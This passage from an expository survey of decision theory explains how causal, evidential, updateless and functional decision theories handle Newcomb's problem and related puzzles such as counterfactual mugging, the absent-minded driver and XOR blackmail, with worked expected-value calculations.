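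He introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the payment depends only on the scan. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you cannot form the intention.

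Spohn thinks this conclusion follows only if you leave the decision until noon. The scientist asked you to decide before midnight, and deciding includes refusing to reopen the question. Such a decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Together these bring you $10,000 and a few hours of illness, so the decision is worth making, and at noon you drink.

The same distinction gives two causal graphs for Newcomb's problem. In Eells's graph, the usual one, a common cause influences both the prediction and the player's decision, and CDT recommends two-boxing. In Spohn's graph, the decision influences both the prediction and the act. Deciding to take one box then helps to cause the million to be there, so CDT recommends that decision, and no influence runs backwards in time.

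Spohn accepts the causal verdict on the smoking lesion. But suppose the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, independently of smoking. A rational person should then avoid the desire if she can, and so not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem resembles this second case.

This is a good argument for a player who knew about the game in advance. It is harder to apply to a player who first thinks about the game when she is standing in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that she may find she was committed to one-boxing all along, just as you have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that this suggestion conflicts with the ordinary idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. Neal's version of the problem gives players ample time to do so after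 the predictor has filled the boxes.

The comparison with polar bears does not help much, because nearly everyone asked about polar bears gives the same answer at once, whereas thoughtful people, including Spohn, have changed sides on Newcomb's problem. A predictor that had examined Spohn in 1980 would have found a two-boxer. If the player who decides late had not yet decided when the predictor examined her, it can only have detected traits that would later lead to her decision. Eells's graph represents this case, and in it CDT recommends taking both boxes.

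A later reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also derives one-boxing by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. A two-boxer can accept that such knowledge is evidence about what is in the box and still deny that it should guide the choice.

### Intervening on a policy

Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes another approach, a causal decision theory in which the agent imagines an intervention from outside that sets her policy, rather than her act as in ordinary CDT.

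In Barnett's graph of Newcomb's problem, the policy has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction, so setting it affects both. Policy-based causal decision theory gives a policy f the value

U(f) = Σ P(o | do(policy = f)) × u(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o and "do" marks an intervention. If R is 0.9, setting the policy to one-boxing makes the box full with probability 0.9, and setting it to two-boxing makes that probability 0.1. The values are $900,000 and $101,000, the same as EDT's. In the smoking lesion, however, the arrow runs from the lesion to the policy. Setting the policy does not alter the lesion, so the theory lets the smoker smoke.

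A policy covers situations the agent has never thought about, so the late player also takes one box. But the policy the predictor examined is in the past, like the prediction, so ordinary CDT holds both fixed. Barnett answers that the influence that matters comes from having been the kind of agent who takes the act. This replaces CDT's rule, and the main support for the new rule is Barnett's intuition that it should matter that a reliable predictor tracks the choice. Barnett agrees with Joyce that one-boxers' larger winnings prove nothing, and does not rely on them. The theory must also bar the agent from conditioning on some of what she sees, since otherwise she would abandon the policy on seeing that a transparent box is full.

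Causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes with some predictors, even when it evaluates policies instead of individual acts. Neal's predictor knows a player's height and schooling and how other people like her have chosen. Barnett's claim that what an agent would choose causally determines the prediction, up to the predictor's reliability, is false of this predictor. The player's category may influence both her policy and the prediction, but her policy does not influence the prediction. Changing her policy would leave the contents of the box the same, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. For the same reason, Spohn's argument fails against such a predictor, and binding oneself in advance would not change the prediction.

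### Being the predictor's simulation

David Lewis observed that one way to predict a person's choice is to make a replica of her, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would similarly require a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts. Such a simulation is beyond present technology and may never be possible. But if a predictor could run one, ordinary CDT, applied to an act at the moment of choice, might recommend taking one box.

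Suppose the predictor runs one simulation of the player and fills the real opaque box only if the simulated player takes just that box. The simulated player has the same memories and sees the same room as the real one, so a player cannot tell which of the two she is. If she is real, the contents of the box are already settled, but if she is the simulation, her choice will determine whether the predictor fills the real box.

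Let z be the probability she gives to being the simulation. In the simplest case, she wants the real person to have as much money as possible, whichever of the two she is. By CDT's reckoning, choosing one box over two gains

z × $1,000,000 − (1 − z) × $1,000.

The expected gain from one-boxing is positive when z is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either player, the expected gain is $499,500. The calculation holds the other player's choice fixed, as CDT requires, and doesn't depend on the two players choosing alike.

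Even a very slight suspicion that she is in a simulation is enough for her to take one box. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the predictor uses a simulation, and that if it does, she is as likely to be simulated as real. Then z is 0.005, and one-boxing gains about $4,000. The threshold is about the same as for Weber's player, who thought the predictor might still revise the box.

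If she instead cares only about her own money, not the real person's, and the simulation ends as soon as she has chosen, the million is worth nothing to her when she is simulated. Two-boxing is then better for any z below 1. The simulated player reasons the same way and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the real person's box empty. She would still take both boxes if the simulation continued and she could spend simulated money, because her simulated choice determines what goes in the real person's box, not the one in front of her.

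Between these extremes, let k be the value she places on a dollar for the real person if she is simulated, compared with a dollar for herself if she is real. She should take one box if

z × k × $1,000,000 > (1 − z) × $1,000.

If z is one half, k only has to exceed 0.001. A simulated player remembers the real person's life as her own, so she might easily care that much. For someone who intends to give the winnings to charity, k is 1, because the charity gets the same money whichever player she is.

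Neal's argument assumes functionalism, the view that anything that runs the right processes is conscious, whether made of cells or circuits. Someone who rejects functionalism may be sure that she is conscious and that no simulation could be. For her, z is zero, so under CDT she should take both boxes. A faithful simulation would still reproduce her reasoning, including her certainty that she is real, so the predictor would leave her box empty.

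The advice becomes less simple when the predictor doesn't trust a single simulation. Neal notes that if it runs several unreliable ones, the player may do best to choose at random. Suppose it runs three and follows the majority, and she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the three or the real player. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulated players disagree. If each of them takes one box with probability p, that happens with probability 2p(1 − p). With k equal to 1, one-boxing gains

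0.75 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 0.25 × $1,000,

which is positive only if p(1 − p) is greater than 1/6,000. When she is certain that the others will take one box, she can safely take both, since the majority will be for one box without her. But all four players reason alike, so they cannot all do this and still get the million. The two acts are equally good when p is about 0.9998, and if p moves slightly away from that value, the better act pulls it back. She therefore takes one box almost always, but not quite. When she is certain that the others will take both, she can't change the majority either, so she takes both as well. A group of copies who all expect two-boxing will stay with it and win $1,000.

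With one simulation, and enough concern for the real person, the argument works for a player who first hears of the problem when the boxes are in front of her. The simulated player also first hears of it at that point, before the predictor has filled the real box, so a player in this position cannot be sure that the box has already been filled. One could object that this changes the problem, since Nozick's chooser knows that the predictor has already acted. The predictor cannot restore that knowledge by telling her that she is the real player if it told the simulation the same thing. She would need evidence that no simulated player could have, and CDT would then recommend taking both boxes.

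## How does updateless decision theory choose?

A follower of CDT may take one box because she can't tell whether she is the real player or the predictor's simulation. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends one-boxing without relying on that uncertainty. A UDT agent treats itself as a program and chooses the best output for that program to give wherever it runs. The argument from types requires a player who is unsure of her own type, but a UDT agent can read all of its source code and still take one box.

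### Origins in 2009

UDT took shape on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. The next month, *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) described a perfectly honest predictor called Omega that has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

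Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. You can't sign a contract before the toss that binds you to pay, because you hear about the game only after the coin has landed. An agent that pays must therefore do so because of how it makes decisions.

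Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) followed in August. Yudkowsky had been discussing a "timeless" decision theory without publishing it, and Dai combined ideas from the forum with his own to make a complete alternative. The name "updateless" came later. Dai had been thinking along these lines for some time. The *Timeline of decision theory* lists a 2006 email that he came to regard as an early form of UDT.

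### The absent-minded driver

In September 2009 Dai applied the new theory to a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had published in 1997. A driver will come to two exits that look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Since he can't tell the exits apart, he must treat them alike, but he may choose at random. If he drives on with probability p each time, a trip is worth on average

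4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best plan is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

When he reaches an exit, he may start to wonder which one it is. Under his plan he comes to the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so 60% of the exits he comes to are first exits. If he therefore gives probability 0.6 to being at the first, he values p at

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

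which is highest when p is 1/3. But if he drives on with probability 1/3 at both exits, his trips are worth only 1 on average.

One mistake here is keeping the figure of 0.6, which is correct only for p = 2/3. A commenter on Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) replaced it with 1/(1 + p), the share of exits reached that are first exits, for any p. The value is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. The commenter warned against maximizing this quantity, because it counts a trip past both exits twice although the driver is paid once. Trips with p = 0.53 pay about 1.28 on average, less than the 4/3 from p = 2/3. Milano and Perea nevertheless defend 0.53 as the result of proper Bayesian updating. They argue that only a driver who adopts it is safe from a series of bets, offered at different times, that is sure to lose him money.

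A UDT agent finds the p with the highest average payoff at the end of the trip, which is 2/3, and drives on with that probability without estimating which exit it is at. Dai wondered why the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, who had studied the puzzle in 1997, had instead developed a more complicated test for decisions made at an exit. If the driver can randomize, the planned choice always passes their test, but other choices may pass it too. If he can't randomize, no choice passes, although he can see in advance that driving on (worth 1) is better than leaving at the first exit (worth 0).

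The puzzle is weaker evidence against updating than it first appears. Every trip includes at least one exit, so a driver who learns only that he is at an exit can't rule out any trip, and 2/3 is still best. A commenter on *CDT=EDT=UDT* observes that EDT also gives 2/3 if the driver reasons about his location by the self-sampling assumption, under which he regards himself as a random one of the observers who actually exist. The driver is also unusual because he forgets. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz expects plans and later choices to agree when an agent's basic desires stay fixed and she updates by conditioning, and he mentions the driver as someone whose beliefs change in odd ways. A player in Newcomb's problem forgets nothing, but on Dai's account she resembles the driver in that a single decision takes effect in two places.

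### The first version

In Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent is a program with source code S. Its input X contains all its memories and everything it perceives, and its output Y is its act. The agent also has a list of world programs, each of which describes one way the whole world might run. Some of them run S as a part, just as the real world contains the agent. The agent chooses as follows:

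1. It supposes that S returns a particular output Y on input X.
2. It works out what would then happen in every world program, including all the places where S runs on X.
3. It adds up the utilities of the results, weighted by the prior probabilities of the worlds.
4. It does the same for every other possible output, and returns the one with the highest total.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity that the agent maximizes as

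EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E is a set of histories, one for each world program, and U(E) is the utility of E. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would produce these histories if S returned Y on X. Dai calls M the agent's mathematical intuition, because the agent may be unable to calculate exactly what follows from its output. The prior probabilities of the worlds enter the formula through M or U, depending on how one describes the problem.

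The agent never updates in this procedure. Its input still matters, because the agent is looking for the best output for that input, but it doesn't give probability zero to worlds in which it would have seen a different input. Most of these worlds don't affect the choice, because a world program that never runs S on X and doesn't depend on the output in any other way adds the same amount to the total for every Y.

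UDT can therefore learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored on its accuracy. The input is the list of balls drawn so far, so the agent's output for a given list affects its score only if the draws begin with that list. Its best output is the share of red balls among those left, which is also what a Bayesian would report. This is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two red balls.

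In counterfactual mugging, the world that the agent has not seen does affect its choice. Omega must work out what the agent would do on tails, so the agent's output for tails affects what it receives on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100. If it would refuse to pay on tails, it ends with $100 however the coin lands. If it would pay, it ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, for an average of $5,050. UDT therefore pays, because paying gives an average of $4,950 more than refusing, which matches Nesov's calculation.

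### Newcomb's problem as a program

For a perfect predictor, one world program is enough:

1. Run S on X and record the output as the prediction.
2. Put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction is one-boxing, and otherwise leave it empty.
3. Run S on X again and record the output as the choice.
4. Pay the player the contents of whatever she chose.

The input X contains the rules of the game and the observation of one transparent box and one closed box. If S returns one-boxing on X, it does so in both step 1 and step 3, and the player gets $1,000,000. If S returns two-boxing, she gets $1,000. The other two payoffs, $1,001,000 and nothing, would require the same program to give different outputs for the same input. The agent therefore compares only $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

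The dominance argument holds the contents of the box fixed and compares two possible outputs in step 3. A defender of CDT will say this is the right comparison, because the box was filled or left empty in step 2 and the player chooses in step 3. UDT keeps this order of events but differs from CDT on what the agent is choosing, because it evaluates the output of S in both steps together.

Suppose the predictor makes a mistake 1% of the time. The agent can represent this with two world programs. One is the program above, with a prior probability of 0.99. The other, with a prior probability of 0.01, reverses the prediction before filling the box.

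| Output of S | No mistake (0.99) | Mistake (0.01) | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

These values are the same as EDT's for an accuracy, R, of 0.99, and UDT one-boxes above the same threshold of 0.5005. EDT treats the act as evidence about something the player does not fully know, such as her type, so under EDT a player in the two-type model who is certain of her type should take both boxes. A UDT agent has reason to one-box because the predictor runs S too, and this reason remains even if the agent knows that it is S and knows every line of S.

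The agent also doesn't need to know whether it is running in step 1 or step 3. A CDT player who might be a simulation takes one box only if she cares enough about the real person's money. UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and the agent's preferences over them stay the same whatever it sees. It can value one copy of itself more than another, but it can't start to favour a copy on learning that it is that copy. People do seem to have self-centred preferences like this, so this substantially restricts which agents UDT can describe.

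### Two numbered copies

UDT 1.0 chooses its output for each input separately, when it receives that input. In February 2010 Dai published a case where this fails. Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Suppose you are number 1 and follow UDT 1.0. To evaluate A, you must decide what copy 2 would do if S returned A on input 1. Copy 2 runs the same program on a different input, so its choice isn't obvious. If you think it would also choose A, then by symmetry it would choose B if you did, and you would get nothing either way, which can't be right. If you think it would choose the other letter, you would get $10 either way. You might as well choose A, but copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A.

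In the discussion that followed, one reader pointed out that some forms of mathematical intuition would solve the problem. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 assumes that copy 1 will choose A, then copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. Another reader objected that this just puts the desired answer into the intuition beforehand. The objection seems right, because a suitable choice of M can make UDT 1.0 return any output, so showing that some choice gives the correct output does not defend the rule.

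The fault goes beyond breaking ties. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two signals an agent sees, and it must then ask for either $10 or $20. It gets that sum if it would have asked for the same sum on seeing the other signal, and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects itself to ask for $10 on the other signal will ask for $10 here too. Each choice is the best response to the other, but the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20.

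Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, is to put the input aside at first. The agent considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs and calculates its expected utility, which McAllister writes as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

M(f, E) is now the probability of the histories E if S carried out the whole mapping f. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest value, and only then looks at its input X and returns f*(X).

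The numbered copies have four possible mappings. Two give the same letter for both numbers and are worth nothing. The other two, "A for 1 and B for 2" and "B for 1 and A for 2", are worth $10 to each copy. Both copies run the same program, so they break this tie in the same way. If they choose "A for 1 and B for 2", copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both are paid. In the problem with two signals, always asking for $20 is clearly the best mapping.

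The mappings are policies, and UDT 1.1 is the version that fits the usual definition of UDT. Meacham's cohesive rule is similar in form. It picks the strategy that is best according to the agent's initial probabilities, but its causal version takes both boxes if the predictor acted before the player was born. UDT 1.1 still takes one box in that case, provided the predictor ran S, because the connection between prediction and choice doesn't depend on when either happened.

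The new version doesn't help agents that run different programs. If Omega had labelled the copies with a spade and a club, two agents with different source code might put the symbols in different orders and choose the same letter. Dai had hoped that agents could reach a fair agreement by reasoning about how their outputs are connected. He thought that if this isn't always enough for copies of one agent, it might never be enough for agents with different preferences.

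### Three ideas in one theory

UDT 1.1 combines three ideas that are easy to confuse. The agent weighs worlds by their prior probabilities instead of updating. It chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. And when it supposes that its program gives a different output in one place, it supposes the same change everywhere the program runs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats the choice of policies as a separate insight from logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a computation gave an output that it does not actually give. The use of the prior is also separate from the choice of policies, because each can occur without the other.

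The link is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a follower of CDT assigns probability p to the other copy cooperating. It values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so it defects whatever p is. Neither copy affects the other, but both must give the same output. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so an agent that recognises the link cooperates.

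In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the link between the player's choice and the prediction is enough to explain what updateless decision theory chooses. The player sees the same closed box whether it is full or empty, so updating on that sight would change nothing. There is only one possible input, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act.

Without the link, an agent that never updates will take two boxes. Suppose it assigns a prior probability of 0.34 to the predictor's program returning one-boxing, and holds this fixed while it compares its own policies. One-boxing is then worth $340,000 and two-boxing $341,000, the same figures as for the CDT player who gave the opaque box a 0.34 probability of being full. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for any other prior too. This agent chooses between policies without updating, but it still misses the million whenever the predictor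 predicts it correctly.

Choosing a program long in advance doesn't restore the link either. *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a programmer who writes a program to play against Omega. Omega makes its prediction by running a program drawn independently of the one the programmer writes. The programmer could write a program that takes one box if two numbers in its input are equal and both boxes otherwise, or one that always takes both. The second earns $1,000 more when the numbers are equal and the same amount otherwise, so the programmer should write that one. But a program that is already running, and knows that Omega ran the same code on the same input, seems to face the ordinary Newcomb's problem and has a reason to take one box.

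To take one box in the transparent version, an agent must keep its prior as well as recognise the link between its choice and the prediction. In the world program, the predictor runs S on the input "full" to decide whether to fill the large box, and the player then runs S on what she sees. An agent that recognises the link but updates on seeing a full box gives the empty box probability zero, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. If it keeps its prior, it averages over seeing a full box and seeing an empty one, like a player planning before the prediction, and takes one box.

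| Agent | Opaque box | Transparent, large box full |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the prior and chooses policies, but ignores the link | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Recognises the link, but updates on what it sees | One box | Two boxes |
| Recognises the link and keeps the prior, but chooses one output at a time (UDT 1.0) | One box | One box |
| Does all three (UDT 1.1) | One box | One box |

UDT 1.0 already evaluates part of a policy, because an output for "full" applies wherever S runs on "full", including inside the predictor. The table is therefore consistent with MacDermott and colleagues, who conclude that an agent in the transparent version must evaluate policies as well as stop updating. In their causal graph, the agent's policy can affect the prediction, which comes too early for a single act to affect.

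Choosing a whole policy can matter when the predictor is stricter. Suppose it fills the large box only if it expects the player to one-box both on seeing the box full and on seeing it empty. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects to two-box in one case concludes that its choice in the other can't change the prediction, so it two-boxes there too. Two-boxing in both cases is therefore stable, with an expected value of $11,000 if the predictor is right 99% of the time. A UDT 1.1 agent compares complete policies, so it one-boxes in both cases, for an expected $990,000.

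The three ideas may not separate perfectly. *CDT=EDT=UDT* argues that updatelessness can't be separated from counterfactual reasoning, although its author had earlier assumed that it could. In the opaque version, for example, suppose the agent is a fast calculator and works out, before choosing, that the predictor's program returned one-boxing. If it updates on this result and holds it fixed, it will take both boxes, just as if it had looked inside. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, a 2010 introduction by a LessWrong user called AlephNeil, makes a similar point in a comment: one-boxing is best if you condition on nothing, and two-boxing is best if you condition on what the predictor predicted. To preserve the link between its choice and the prediction, an agent must sometimes decline to update on mathematics as well as on what it sees.

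### What the algorithm leaves open

UDT gives no general method for finding what is linked to the agent's output. Dai starts with world programs that run S itself, then extends the idea to programs that run something logically equivalent to S, or something that agrees with S only on certain inputs. A real predictor probably wouldn't contain a labelled copy of the player's program. The agent would have to recognise the connection with its mathematical intuition, and neither version includes an account of how that works. McAllister notes that the formalism doesn't even specify how much access M has to the world programs' source code.

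This gap matters for Newcomb's problem because someone has to write the world program. The program above runs S to make the prediction, which leads to one-boxing. Another program could start with the opaque box either full or empty, each with some prior probability, and run S only once, for the choice. Two-boxing would then be worth $1,000 more. Critics in the early discussions complained that a world program can presuppose what depends on the agent's decision, which UDT should settle. One reply was that the program is part of the problem statement, and that a statement in English would be just as hard to get right. That is a good reply if the problem specifies that the predictor runs a simulation. But Nozick didn't specify how the predictor works, so whoever writes the program has to decide whether the box's contents depend on the agent's decision.

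The choice is even less clear for a predictor that relies on statistics. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* considers one that predicts Scots will take one box and the English will take two. This predictor does not run the player's decision procedure, and the post accepts that functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, takes both boxes in this case. A UDT agent would also take both boxes if it counted only the places where its program runs.

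It might not do the same if M treats outputs as evidence. Dai prefers to suppose an output by conditioning on the statement that source code S returns Y on X, using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. UDT 1.0 then resembles EDT without updating on observations. An agent who thinks that people from her country run programs similar to S could treat S's output as evidence about theirs, and so about what the predictor expected of her. She would then one-box against the statistical predictor if the evidence were strong enough. But an agent who was already certain what S returns couldn't condition on any other output, which is the same difficulty that EDT has with acts of probability zero.

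The smoking lesion raises the same question. AlephNeil says that UDT smokes because it discards the supposed correlation between the lesion and the decision. A lesion that makes people smoke without changing what they want must have set part of their program, and UDT chooses as if it could write the whole program. A reader who otherwise liked the account thought this looked like cheating. The argument does assume that the lesion doesn't influence which program the agent runs, but in Neal's version the lesion does, because it tends to make people adopt a certain decision rule.

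Dai acknowledged other gaps in the theory. The agent needs a list of world programs with prior weights, and its behaviour can depend heavily on both the list and the weights. Dai suggested that in the most general case the list should cover every mathematical structure, since we can't rule out that they all exist. Someone must also translate what the agent wants from the physical world into preferences about how programs run, a problem Dai regarded as unsolved. Finally, the formula uses expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics when it weights histories by M. Dai called this a temporary placeholder.

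## How does functional decision theory justify one-boxing?

Functional decision theory (FDT) shares UDT's main idea, that an agent chooses the output of a procedure that may run in several places. UDT relies on the agent's mathematical intuition to work out what depends on that output, while FDT represents the dependencies in a causal graph. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting its decision function's output everywhere the function is computed. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem and still smokes in the smoking lesion, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT recommends in its usual form.

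### Nozick's question for one-boxers

In 1969 Nozick asked one-boxers to explain why they reject dominance in Newcomb's problem but accept it when a gene causes both an act and an illness. Yudkowsky (2010) answers in *Timeless Decision Theory* with an example in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. The difference is due to a gene that makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing gum itself protects slightly against abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. You should therefore chew gum whether or not you have the gene, although a friend who learns that you chew it has reason to worry that you have the gene.

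A follower of CDT would commit to one-boxing before the prediction, but she has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because avoiding it can't change her genes. Yudkowsky concludes that Newcomb's Problem and the gum problem differ in structure.

A two-boxer can accept this and reply that the difference has disappeared by the time the boxes are on the table. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) is meant to answer this reply. It treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation and includes that output in the causal graph. Spohn's argument was weakest for a player who had not yet decided when the predictor examined her. TDT avoids this difficulty because the output of a computation has no date. The predictor can work it out one day and the player the next, just as two people can do the same sum on different days.

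### Adding the decision function to the graph

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea into FDT. Their paper, *Functional Decision Theory*, introduces the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between systems that compute the same function. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6,288 and 1,048, both will show 7,336, although neither affects the other. If the calculators are both pink, their colours have no such link, because if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

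In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's type has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. FDT replaces the type with a node F, which stands for the output of the agent's decision function, and keeps the rest of the graph the same. A follower of CDT sets only the act, while a follower of FDT sets F, which changes both the act and the prediction. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes the rule as choosing the output that has the best effects across every instance of one's decision algorithm.

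In symbols, the value of an act a is

W(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) × u(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o and "do" marks an intervention. F is the function's output for what the agent has observed. If she had observed something else, she would set a different node.

Suppose the predictor's accuracy, R, is 0.99. Setting F to one-boxing makes the player take one box and gives the opaque box a 0.99 probability of being full. Setting F to two-boxing makes her take both boxes and lowers that probability to 0.01. The expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under UDT.

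EDT also gives these figures, but only if the player is unsure what she will do. A player who follows FDT may be almost certain that she will take one box, and so 99% sure that it is full. She still doesn't take both, because to evaluate two-boxing she has to suppose that her decision function returns two-boxing, and under that supposition the predictor would probably have left the box empty. Her beliefs about what the function actually returns don't affect the calculation. FDT, like UDT, therefore doesn't require the player to be unsure of her own choice.

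The dominance argument holds the prediction fixed while the act changes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048, although the sum is still 7,336. If we instead hold fixed the link between act and prediction, one-boxing is better. They accept that every theory yields its own principle of dominance, so no such principle can decide between the theories. A two-boxer might object that a calculator that shows 3,159 is broken, whereas a player who takes both boxes may be working properly.

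Death in Damascus gives FDT's defenders a better argument against holding predictions fixed. In their version, surviving is worth $1,000,000, fleeing costs $1,000, and Death's predictions are never wrong. An agent who follows Joyce's version of CDT ends up almost evenly undecided between the two cities and values each at $500,500. She is then offered a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, for $1. Letting the coin decide would give her a real 50% chance of survival, but she also values that at $500,500, so she refuses to pay, even though she is certain that she will die without the coin. A follower of FDT expects to die in either city, so the coin is worth $499,500 to her. EDT also recommends buying the coin. The example therefore supports linking the prediction to the act, but it doesn't favour FDT over EDT.

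### XOR blackmail

The two theories disagree about a problem that Soares and Fallenstein devised, called XOR blackmail ("XOR" means that exactly one of two things is true). A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only in one of two cases:

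- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

She knows all this when the letter arrives. Under EDT she should pay because, given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, whereas refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000.

Suppose that 1% of houses like hers have termites. The table shows what each policy costs.

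| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Her policy affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. In FDT's graph, a path therefore runs from F through the prediction to the letter, but no path runs from F to the termites. Setting F to "refuse" saves her $990 on average, so she refuses. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying can't remove termites.

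The tickle defence doesn't help a follower of EDT here, because her act and the termites have no common cause that she could discover by introspection. She would pay even if she knew herself perfectly. Her act and the termites are independent until the letter arrives, and they become correlated because the predictor writes in only two of the four possible cases. The "observe" instruction in Di Lavore and colleagues' program creates a correlation in the same way.

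An evidentialist can point out that, among people who get the letter, those who pay lose far less. She can also agree with FDT by not updating on the letter. If she conditions only on each policy, the expected losses are those in the table, and refusing to pay is better. XOR blackmail is therefore evidence against combining EDT with updating, but not against treating one's policy as evidence.

### Why a follower of FDT smokes

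In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion causes cancer whatever the agent's decision function returns. The causal graph has an arrow from the function's output to smoking but none to cancer, so FDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares represent the lesion as a change in what the agent wants, which she can't detect. She therefore computes one function if she has the lesion and another if she doesn't. The first function's output affects her act only if she has the lesion. If the probability that she has it is 0.5 and smoking is worth $1,000 to a person with the lesion, deciding to smoke gains $500 on average and leaves her risk of cancer unchanged.

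They nevertheless consider the smoking lesion example badly confused and recommend that philosophers drop it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. An agent who believes in the correlation must therefore be unaware that the people around her decide differently than she does.

Lewis complained that one-boxers "manage the news", choosing an act for what it would tell them rather than for what it would bring about. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) uses FDT to show that one-boxing need not involve this, at least not in the way that EDT does. FDT gives the player a reason to one-box without giving her a reason to act on every correlation between her acts and things she would like to be true.

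### Two changes to causal decision theory

FDT makes two separate changes to CDT, according to MacDermott and colleagues. It evaluates decision rules without conditioning on what the agent has seen, and it uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. They write the value of a decision rule as

E[U | do(rule)],

which is the agent's expected utility if she intervenes on her rule. A theory can make either change without the other. It can also condition instead of intervening, which gives six theories in all. The table shows their answers in three problems.

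| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, large box full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| EDT without updating | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT without updating | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The twins in the last column run identical source code in separate rooms. Physically changing how one twin's code compiles would not change the other's behavior, so CDT recommends defecting even without updating. An agent who instead considers a logical intervention, which changes how the code compiles everywhere, cooperates.

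One-boxing does not require FDT's unusual, logical notion of causation. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph, as in Barnett's, the prediction depends physically on the player's decision rule, so CDT without updating also recommends one box. The logical notion matters when her rule has no physical influence on the prediction, for instance if the predictor worked out what she would do without examining her.

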